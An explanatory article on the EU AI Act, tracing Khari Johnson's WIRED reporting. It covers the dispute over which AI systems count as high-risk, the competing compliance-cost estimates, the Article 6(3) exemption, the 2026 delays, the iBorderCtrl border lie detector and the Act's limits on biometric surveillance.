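# Khari Johnson's WIRED coverage of the EU AI Act and the dispute over "high-risk" AI

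## Johnson's reporting and the law he followed

Khari Johnson is an American technology reporter who covered artificial intelligence for the magazine WIRED while the European Union was negotiating its Artificial Intelligence Act. The European Commission proposed this regulation, usually called the AI Act, in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Many of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies may sell and use these systems only if the systems meet strict requirements. In September 2021, Johnson wrote an article for WIRED about the dispute over which systems should count as high-risk.

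Johnson grew up in San Diego and studied journalism at San Francisco State University, according to *Khari Johnson*, his staff page at The Markup, where he now works. Before covering AI, he spent four years as an editor for Patch, AOL's network of community news sites, according to a biography at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, where he held a fellowship in 2024–25. His beat at Patch included Imperial Beach, California, and he wrote a column that explained city council agendas in plain English before the meetings. In 2016 the technology news site VentureBeat made him the first hire for its AI Channel, a small reporting team, and he wrote its AI Weekly column.

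WIRED then hired him to cover AI. Talking Biz News, which reports on business journalism, announced the move and noted that at VentureBeat he had covered where ethics and policy meet, and technical fields such as computer vision and natural language processing. He became a senior staff writer at WIRED and later moved to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California that includes The Markup.

The Pulitzer Center's *Khari Johnson*, a short profile of him as a grantee, says he first covered AI as consumer technology, with a focus on products and profit, until "human rights abuses and extreme power imbalances" turned him towards its effects on society. The Virginia biography similarly describes his WIRED work as stories about technology, policy and power that often dealt with how AI can harm people and deepen inequality. Such profiles usually come from the subject or have his approval, so they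 are best read as Johnson's own account of his aims.

### The WIRED articles

Three of his WIRED articles bear on the subject:

- September 2021: "The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'", on the dispute over which systems belong in the EU law's strictly regulated category.
- January 2022: *A Move for 'Algorithmic Reparation' Calls for Racial Justice in AI*, on a proposal to judge AI models partly by whether they shift power.
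- October 2022: "Biden's AI Bill of Rights Is Toothless Against Big Tech", on a White House blueprint for AI rights that had no legal force.

Only the first article is directly about the AI Act. Its text was not available, so the following account of the dispute is based on the original documents, and none of the detail is attributed to Johnson.

The January 2022 article better shows how Johnson approached the field. He described supporters of "algorithmic reparation" who wanted AI developers to learn from librarians, who have long had to think about how to collect information on people ethically and what belongs in a collection. Even if a model performed well and passed a fairness test, these supporters would still ask whether it shifted power. Johnson connected the idea to earlier recommendations by Timnit Gebru, a former Google AI researcher. The EU's draft law instead addressed harm through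 categories of use and lists of technical requirements.

Sources disagree on who wrote the October 2022 article. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a news report from the day of the White House announcement, quotes the "toothless" verdict and names Johnson. So does The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, which gives the full title. Mind Matters (2022), a news and commentary site, credits the same title to Jennifer Conrad and dates it two days later. The passages that Common Dreams and Mind Matters quote make the same point in different words, so WIRED may have run two versions. The evidence favours Johnson as the author of the first.

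WIRED also covered AI regulation in two pieces that can't safely be attributed to Johnson, because the magazine's audio listings for them name no author. *The Fight Over Which Uses of AI Europe Should Outlaw* returned to the EU law, including the question of lie detectors at borders. *Spooked by ChatGPT, US Lawmakers Want to Create an AI Regulator* covered a congressional hearing where senators from both parties and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the United States needed a new federal agency.

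### The April 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, a little over four months before Johnson's article. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an explainer from the same year, gives its aims as bringing AI into line with "European values" and making Europe a leader in "trustworthy AI". The draft regulated AI mainly by what people use it for, and sorted those uses into four tiers. For example, it treated face-matching software differently when used to unlock a phone than when used to pick a suspect out of a crowd.

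The top tier covered practices that the Commission wanted to ban. These included manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, "social scoring" by public authorities (rating people on their behaviour or personal traits, with consequences for how the authorities treat them), and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems formed the second tier and were legal if they met certain conditions. The third tier required only transparency, so that people would know when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Everything else, from video games to spam filters, fell into a minimal tier, which was supposed to include most AI applications. This tier carried no new obligations, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

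Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the draft because hiring is on Annex III, the law's list of sensitive uses. The company that develops the software and puts it on the market is the "provider". Before selling it, the provider has to set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping and make sure that a person can oversee the results. The software then has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider does this check itself for many uses on the list, and an outside body does it for some. The employer that buys the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system performs. The 2021 draft called this party the "user", and the final law calls it the "deployer".

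If the same company also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, its only duty for that product is to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. Selling a spam filter for the recruiter's inbox would add no new duties.

Classifying a product as high-risk therefore adds a great deal of cost and work. If hiring were removed from Annex III, most of the work in the example would no longer be required. Legal scholars have also read the law as preventing national governments from adding their own AI rules for systems in the minimal tier. If they are right, a use that avoided the high-risk label would also avoid stricter national AI rules, although data protection and anti-discrimination law would still cover it.

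The Heinrich Böll Foundation observed that it is also hard to draw the line between regulating the most worrying applications and prohibiting them. Social scoring is a good example. The final Act extended the ban on social scoring to private companies but still allowed lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argues that this exemption permits scoring within a single sector, such as the suspicion scores that France's family payments agency gives to benefit recipients.

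The Act's risk tiers are built on European product safety law. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, a 2025 law review article, Kaminski and Selbst criticise the choice to treat AI systems as products when many of them work more like bureaucratic processes. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards. The Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that are private but governed by EU law. A dispute over what "high-risk" means in practice can therefore continue in a standards committee long after the Act has passed.

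The product model also affects what an injured person can do. Under the final Act, people can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. But Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the Act, despite its stated concern for fundamental rights, though they say people may be able to invoke some provisions in national courts. This gives little protection to the job applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last, who would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

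### From proposal to law

In September 2021 none of this was settled, because the Commission can propose EU laws but cannot pass them. Passing them is up to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, with different ministers for different subjects. (The Council is separate from the European Council, where heads of state and government set the EU's general direction, and from the Council of Europe, which is not part of the EU.) Parliament and the Council each write their own version of the Commission's text. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in a trilogue, a closed and informal negotiation, to agree on one draft, which Parliament and the Council put to a formal vote. Kaminski and Selbst compare this to a conference between the two houses of the US Congress, but with the Commission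 as a third party.

The Commission chose a regulation, which binds companies and governments directly, rather than a directive, which requires each country to pass its own law and tends to produce a patchwork of national rules. The Act lists sensitive uses in an annex, which is as binding as the main articles but easier to update. The Act also lets the Commission change certain parts, including the high-risk list, without repeating the full legislative procedure.

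The main steps were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal after three days of talks |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its approval |
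| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

In June 2023, Parliament adopted its opening position for the trilogue. It voted on the law itself nine months later. One Decision's *Is the European Union Saving us from the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), a podcast episode from the week of the June vote, mistakenly said that Parliament had "passed legislation".

Between the proposal and that vote, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the model behind it had no single intended use. The four tiers depend on knowing what a system is for, so a model that can draft a poem or screen a job application does not fit any of them. The legislators added separate duties for "general-purpose AI", models that can serve many tasks. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data, and the most powerful models require extra testing. Kaminski and Selbst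 treat these late additions as a departure from the original framework.

The Act's rules were set to apply in stages after it entered into force. The bans took effect after six months, in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models after twelve. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them and simplifying the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament endorsed the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted them on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Shumaker. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, gives 27 July as the date they entered into force, days before the old deadline.

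The amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. A company selling software that ranks job applicants won't have to meet the high-risk requirements until more than six years after Johnson wrote about the fight to define them.

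## How an AI system comes to be called high-risk, and who tried to change the rule

Article 6 of the Commission's draft, a classification rule of about half a page, determined whether the maker of job-ranking software had to do any of this work. Over the next three years, companies, national governments, members of the European Parliament and campaign groups fought over what the rule should cover.

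### The two routes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) classifies an AI system by its intended purpose, the use its provider describes in the instructions and sales material. A system can qualify as high-risk through product safety law or Annex III.

The product-safety route is for AI in goods that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. To count as high-risk, the AI must be either the product itself or a safety component of it, and EU law must already require an outside body to check that product before sale. If a toy maker may certify a toy alone, the AI inside it is not high-risk under this route, even if it affects safety. Cars and aircraft come under older safety laws, and the draft did not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU would have to take the AI requirements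 into account when it next wrote rules under those laws.

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. Under the 2021 draft, any system intended for a listed use was high-risk, with no further test.

To draw up the list, the Commission screened a large pool of AI uses, including 132 from a draft report by an international standards body. It asked how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether they could realistically opt out and whether anyone could reverse the result. Parliament had asked in 2020 for a list that also included political campaigns, taxation and brokering. The Commission left these out, partly because it thought other laws dealt with them and partly because it saw too little evidence of harm. Parliament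 eventually got its way on elections, and the final Annex III covers AI intended to influence how people vote.

The Commission could add uses to the list only within the eight areas, and only if they were at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a dangerous use in any other area would require new legislation.

### One hiring tool, from classification to sale

A company with 20 employees might sell a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the 2021 draft, the tool would be high-risk because the employment section of Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment, including screening and filtering applications. The product-safety route wouldn't apply, since the tool isn't part of a machine or a medical device. The company could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its tool was harmless.

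The company first has to identify the risks it can foresee, including those from misuse it could reasonably expect, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It might find, for example, that the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of whom took time off to raise children. It also has to test the tool against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, and keep the risk assessment up to date while the tool is in use.

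The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large collection of CVs is free of errors, and the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". The company may also process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, it would struggle to tell whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently.

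The technical documentation must contain enough information for an authority to judge whether the tool complies. The tool must keep automatic logs, and its instructions must state its accuracy and how well it works for the groups of people it will assess. The company must also design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, watch for the tendency to over-rely on it and override a ranking, though the company can't ensure that a busy recruiter will do so.

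The company also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and staff responsibilities. The draft let small companies scale this system to their size, but it still became the most disputed item in the argument about costs.

The last step is the conformity assessment, which the company carries out itself for a hiring tool. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in a public EU database. If it later changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Once the tool is on sale, the company must report serious incidents and correct or withdraw the tool if it breaks the rules.

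So no outsider has to examine the tool before employers start using it. The Commission reserved outside checks mainly for products that already needed them and for remote biometric identification.

### What the label would cost

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-industry US think tank. Mueller put the cost of the Act at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment in Europe would fall by almost 20%. The Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave a yearly cost of €10.9 billion by 2025. The Center also warned that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

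Mueller's data came from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did for the Commission with two consultancies. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which came out in the same month as Johnson's article, CEPS objected to his use of the study.

Most of the dispute concerns a single figure, 17%. The study priced five sets of requirements for an average AI system, which it assumed would cost €170,000 to develop:

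- data: €2,763
- documentation: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733
- human oversight: €7,764

These add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. A company would pay the full amount only if it had done none of this work before.

CEPS suspected that Mueller had multiplied the 17% by all AI investment in the EU, and the figures support this. The higher forecast available to the Commission had yearly investment rising from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, a total of €182 billion. Seventeen per cent of that is €30.9 billion.

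This calculation applies the full cost to every AI system in Europe, including spam filters. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the total to about €3.1 billion. Accounting for companies' existing practices would reduce it further.

The Commission's estimate was much smaller. It excluded robustness and accuracy, because companies have to make their products work anyway, and human oversight, because that is a running cost for the customer. This brought the total to about €10,800 per system. The Commission then subtracted roughly another third for work that companies would do without the law, to reach €6,000–7,000. It called this 4–5% of the development cost, though dividing the figures gives 4% at most.

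| | Center for Data Innovation | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost as a share of development cost | 17% | 4–5% |
| Share of AI systems that bear it | All | 5–15% |
| Cost in 2025 | €10.9 billion | €100–500 million |

The Commission added about €100 million for outside checks. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson stressed that the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study have to be read as separate sources, because the Commission sometimes interpreted the study's figures differently. They wrote that the Center had apparently missed this.

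Mueller defended his estimate to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. He said that the sectors covered by the high-risk label made up as much as 35% of the European economy and that the 10% assumption was arbitrary. He added that the share would probably grow because the definitions were vague and regulators could extend the list. The Commission and CEPS replied that Annex III lists specific uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers only AI that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

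Mueller's defence doesn't justify the €31 billion figure, because even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, 35% of his total would be about €11 billion. His doubts about the 10% were more reasonable, and CEPS itself accepted that researchers could challenge that assumption. In a 2022 survey led by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, 33% of European AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk. AppliedAI later classified 106 business AI systems and found that 18% were high-risk, but could not decide about another 40%. Neither sample represents all AI in Europe, and the start-ups were judging their own products against an unfinished law. But both results are above the Commission's range, and the large undecided group suggests that nobody could have known the true share in 2021.

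The argument about small firms is more evenly balanced. CEPS had estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The upper figure plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is probably where Mueller's €400,000 came from. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices and would apply only in a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already had such systems under product safety law.

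That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for the 20-person hiring company, which has probably never had to comply with product safety law. Mueller also pointed out that a cost established companies have already paid is a barrier to new ones. He had the better argument on this point, although €400,000 is the top of the range and most of it is a one-off expense.

People kept citing the larger number after CEPS's correction. In March 2026, when the EU was about to delay the high-risk rules, The Parliament Magazine published an opinion piece headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The same month, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, cited a €319,000 figure from the Commission's 2021 work and a newer €600,000 estimate from the German AI Association.

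### Models with no intended purpose

Under the 2021 draft, the developer of a large language model would have had no high-risk duties, because general-purpose AI has no single use to classify. If the 20-person company built its ranking tool on such a model, it would be the provider and responsible for training data it had never seen.

Large technology companies wanted to keep roughly this division of labour. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, reported in February 2023 that Google and Microsoft had pressed for the duties to fall on businesses that use general-purpose AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on the models' developers. OpenAI had made a similar case to EU officials in 2022, according to a paper that Time magazine published the following year. The company argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk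 ways.

The companies had a point, because a model's developer can't foresee every use, and the risks of ranking job applicants are quite different from those of drafting poems. But only the developer can examine the training data or change how the model behaves. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from the nonprofit The Future Society, also reported a concern that unpredictable models could hold back the businesses that build on them. The memo estimated that Parliament's proposed rules would cost a provider between 0.07% and 1.34% of its investment in a general-purpose model. For a small company with a hiring tool, the share could be many times higher.

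The legislators changed their minds several times about how to regulate general-purpose AI systems. In late 2021, a draft in the Council exempted these systems unless someone gave them a regulated use. By December 2022, the Council wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to them and settle the details later, but exempt providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. Parliament preferred separate duties for "foundation models", the large models that other companies build on. In November 2023, as the trilogue neared its end, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

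The final Act does not label general-purpose models high-risk. Providers must document their models, summarise the training data, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and give businesses that build on a model enough information to meet their own duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

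The hiring company remains the provider of its ranking tool, but it can now ask the model's developer for help. Under the Act, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, instead of using a specialist tool, can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The trilogue also reopened the classification of listed uses. Under the 2021 draft, a program that only put CVs into a standard format could be high-risk because it was intended for recruitment. Its maker would have had to meet nearly all the same requirements as the maker of the ranking tool, with little benefit to applicants. Supporters of an exemption wanted to exclude such programs so that companies and regulators could concentrate on systems that affect decisions.

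The Council's version exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object.

In September 2023, 118 civil society organisations called on the legislators to drop these changes and restore the Commission's rule. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They expected companies to underestimate the risks of their own systems, authorities to lack the staff to catch them, and countries to reach different answers about the same kind of system.

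The Commission had shared some of this concern while preparing the 2021 proposal. It considered having no list and making each provider assess its own system against general criteria, but rejected the idea because companies would face too much legal uncertainty and extra cost just to find out whether the rules applied. The exemption is narrower than the rejected idea because it keeps the list and only lets providers argue that their listed systems aren't high-risk, but it brings back some of the same uncertainty.

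Under the final Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a text.
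- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that checks whether a teacher has graded inconsistently could qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so its provider can't use the exemption. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. The program that reformats CVs can probably use the exemption, but the ranking tool almost certainly can't, even if its maker describes the ranking as mere preparation for the recruiter's decision.

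The profiling rule answers much of the campaigners' objection, since many of the most worrying uses on the list involve evaluating individuals. The legislators dropped Parliament's three-month check. The Act as passed in 2024 requires a provider that claims the exemption to write down its reasons before selling the system, register it in the EU database and show the assessment to an authority on request. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But they can do this only after the system is on the market, and they need enough staff to check.

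### Guidelines, standards and the delay

A provider that wanted to rely on Article 6(3) needed to know what counts as a "narrow procedural task" or as "materially influencing" a decision. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and ones that are not. The Commission missed the deadline and published draft guidelines in May 2026.

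The technical standards came even later. A system that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, which makes the conformity assessment much simpler. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that date and then an extended deadline in August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

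The missing standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, and *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the result as a fixed timeline. The duties will therefore start on the new dates in December 2027 and August 2028, whether or not the standards are finished.

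CEN and CENELEC published one of the standards in October 2026. It covers quality management systems, the item that made up most of the disputed €400,000. The European Parliament briefing lists the others as still in development, so the hiring company has about a year to prepare without most of the technical detail.

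## Biometric surveillance and lie detectors at borders

The dispute over hiring software was about whether the high-risk requirements were too demanding for companies, but many critics thought those requirements were too weak for AI that reads people's faces and bodies, and they wanted it banned. The June 2022 WIRED article on which uses of AI Europe should outlaw used lie detectors at borders as an example.

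Legislators had to place each of these uses in one of the Act's tiers. Slides that the European Commission prepared on its 2021 draft listed border authorities' use of lie detectors and emotion detection as high-risk. A shop that used software to guess its customers' moods would mainly have had to tell them that it was doing so.

### How iBorderCtrl worked

The EU had already paid for its own border lie detector. According to AlgorithmWatch's short entry *iBorderCtrl*, the EU covered the full €4.5 million cost of the iBorderCtrl research project, which ran from September 2016 to August 2019. The project had 13 partners and ran trials in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. It aimed to speed up land crossings for travellers from outside the EU.

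The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before the trip, the traveller uploads a picture of their passport to a website and answers questions from a computer-animated policeman while a webcam films their face. The traveller then gets a QR code. At the border, a guard scans the code, takes fingerprints and sees a score out of 100 for truthfulness. If the software classifies enough answers as false, it rates the traveller as medium or high risk, and the guard decides what to do next.

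Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University developed the lie detector on the theory that liars give themselves away through tiny facial movements. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, used the project's public documents to work out how it functioned. The software split each answer into one-second clips and described each clip with 38 numbers representing features such as blinking, reddening and head movement. A neural network, trained on clips that the researchers had labelled as truthful or deceptive, scored each clip. The average of those scores determined the verdict on the answer.

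The training clips came from 32 people playing roles in a laboratory. Fifteen played honest travellers, and the other 17 took on false identities and packed a forbidden item in a suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Only ten were women and only ten had an Asian or Arab background, although the system was meant for people arriving from outside the EU.

### Could it detect lies?

In each of nine test rounds, the researchers trained the network without one honest participant and one deceptive one, then tested it on those two. On average, it was right about 76% of the time for the honest participants and 74% for the deceptive ones. But its accuracy ranged from 10% for one deceptive participant to 100% for five others. When the researchers tested it on people included in its training data, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think the network very likely overfitted,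 meaning it learned the quirks of a few individuals instead of general signs of lying.

Even if the 74% and 76% held up at a real border, most of the people flagged would be honest, because most travellers don't lie. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 travellers are lying. The software catches about 37 of them, but it also flags about 232 of the 950 honest travellers. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged traveller is lying:

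P(lie | flagged) = (0.7366 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

About 86% of the flagged travellers would therefore be honest. The 5% share of liars is an assumption, since the project's public documents give no figure, but one traveller in four would have to be lying for half of the flags to be correct. If 5% were lying, even software that was 90% accurate for both groups would flag about two honest travellers for every liar.

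A reporter for The Intercept took the test in 2019 before crossing the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four answers as false, gave her a score of 48 and recommended further checks, which the Hungarian police didn't carry out. She saw her result only after filing a data access request. Four out of 16 matches the laboratory results, in which the software misjudged a quarter of honest answers, but one person's test can't establish an error rate.

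In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) set a different standard, that the software should outperform the officers it advises. They cite research in which untrained people spotted lies 54% of the time and trained parole officers about 77%. Parole interviews differ from border interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the software would outperform a trained guard. Psychologists also disagree about whether these facial movements reveal deceit or only suppressed emotion. Minkin and Brandner concede that this might not matter if the system worked well enough in practice. The trials at the three borders could have helped show whether it did, but the project never published their results.

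Petra Molnar, an immigration lawyer and associate director of the Refugee Law Lab, told WIRED that such systems cast everyone as suspicious and shift the burden of proof onto travellers, according to People of Color in Tech's *AI Lie Detectors At Borders* (2023). She also pointed out that people may avoid an official's eyes because of their culture, religion or past trauma, and that others can mistake this for lying. More varied training data might reduce those mistakes, but her first objection applies even to a lie detector that works.

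### The project's defence and the court case

George Boultadakis, who coordinated the project, told Courthouse News that the system was safe because it combined the lie detector with other analyses. A weak signal can be useful alongside better ones, but the project never measured how many people the lie detector flagged, how often it was wrong or whether it made more mistakes with some groups. According to *iBorderCtrl*, an account of the affair by Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, the EU's home affairs commissioner had to admit this in reply to Breyer's questions. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the lie detector made the overall assessment better or worse.

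On its website, the project team argued that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. That argument would no longer hold if border forces made the test compulsory. In its final report, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS as *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the team wrote that the work had "validated the basic concept" and described extensive pilots with border guards in all three countries. Johansson (2020), in *Parliamentary question*, told Parliament on the Commission's behalf that the trials had involved only project staff and that nobody had planned to pilot a working system. This is hard to reconcile with the final report, or with the fact that a journalist took the test.

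Breyer asked for the project's documents in 2018 and sued when the EU's research agency withheld most of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, and the agency released many more documents with parts blacked out. The agency could still withhold details of iBorderCtrl's own technology, including its error risks and legal assessment, to protect the partners' commercial interests.

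On 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Breyer's appeal but found fault with the reasoning of the lower court, the General Court, as the law firm De Bandt explains in *Breyer Case*. The General Court had pointed out that the partners were already obliged to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this duty doesn't prove that anyone has complied with it, and can't justify refusing documents that would let the public check. Breyer still lost because the General Court had made this point only in addition to its main grounds.

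One of the documents was a communications plan that the Commission had partly blacked out and others reconstructed. In it, the partners acknowledged that "a statutory legal basis will be required" before border forces could use the lie detector. They planned to approach members of Parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage such a law. Breyer calls this lobbying with research money, and the passages he quotes support him.

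### Live or later, police or private, street or border

Face recognition raised the same choice between a ban and the high-risk label, and the outcome depends on who uses it, when and where. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by matching their faces, or other features such as their gait, against a database. Passport gates don't count, because travellers take part knowingly and the system only confirms their identity.

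The final Act bans police from using a camera in a town square to compare every passing face with a list of suspects in real time, unless an exception applies. If they record the video and search it for a face a week later, the Act treats the system as high-risk and allows it under certain conditions. The delay makes less difference to privacy than it might seem, because although a live search can lead to someone being stopped on the spot, a search of old recordings can show where a person went for months.

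The ban covers only law enforcement, so it doesn't apply if a supermarket installs the camera. EU data protection law still restricts the use of biometric data, usually requiring explicit consent or another special justification. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide from a network of digital rights groups, treats such private uses as already illegal. It also cites law professor Douwe Korff's warning that "law enforcement" could include private bodies with policing tasks, such as banks checking for money laundering.

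The ban also doesn't apply at border crossings, because the Act defines public spaces broadly but leaves out borders and migration detention centres. Border guards can therefore scan the faces of people queuing at a checkpoint without the exception that police may need to do the same in a shopping street.

The ban on live identification has three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of certain crimes, such as abduction. *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, gives the other two: police may act on a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and may look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and it can keep the ban complete.

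### From the proposal to the final law

The final Act is closer to the Commission's draft than to what Parliament wanted:

| Use | 2021 proposal | Parliament, June 2023 | December 2023 deal and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public spaces | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with three exceptions |
| Face recognition after the event | High-risk | Banned, except for police investigating serious crimes with court approval | High-risk, with extra conditions for police |
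| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities, mostly a duty to inform elsewhere | Banned in policing, borders, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, high-risk elsewhere |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Banned, whether it targets people or places | Partly banned for predictions about individuals |

Parliament's ban on emotion recognition at borders would probably have stopped a system like iBorderCtrl, but the governments in the Council resisted. *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, the campaign group Fair Trials' response to the December 2023 deal, describes how member states pushed hard to remove or weaken many of the bans. They also secured an exemption from the Act for national security.

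The Act's compromise on predictive policing bans some systems that use a particular person's personality or characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. It doesn't ban software that predicts where crime will happen, which Fair Trials says is widely used across Europe. The high-risk list covers police tools that assess individuals or groups, so software that maps likely burglaries may also escape the duties placed on high-risk systems. Fair Trials objects that such maps reinforce racism in policing. If officers have recorded more crime in a neighbourhood because they patrolled it more, the software will tend to send them back there.

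### The arguments for bans and for exceptions

Campaigners had wanted much broader bans. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) proposed amendments to ban AI lie detectors in migration. In September 2023, 115 organisations and academics signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a joint statement calling for a ban on face recognition in public spaces, whether live or after the fact, by anyone and without exception. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition and all predictive policing, and to stop European companies from exporting banned systems.

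Their case rested partly on the imbalance of power, since a person who needs asylum can hardly refuse a test or challenge its result. They also argued that the data behind these systems reflects past discrimination so deeply that every such system will reproduce it. That claim is too sweeping to prove, but it is a good reason to demand evidence before using any of these systems.

EDRi's guide adds that a ban full of exceptions could give governments a template for legalising live face recognition in public, which no EU country had explicitly done. The argument is strong because to find one missing child, the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past, and the equipment stays in place afterwards.

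EDRi also cites trials in London where live face recognition was right only about 19% of the time, although the police claimed high success rates. Both claims can be true if the critics measure the share of alerts that were wrong and the police measure errors as a share of all faces scanned. As with the lie detector, even a small error rate can make most alerts false when the system scans a large crowd.

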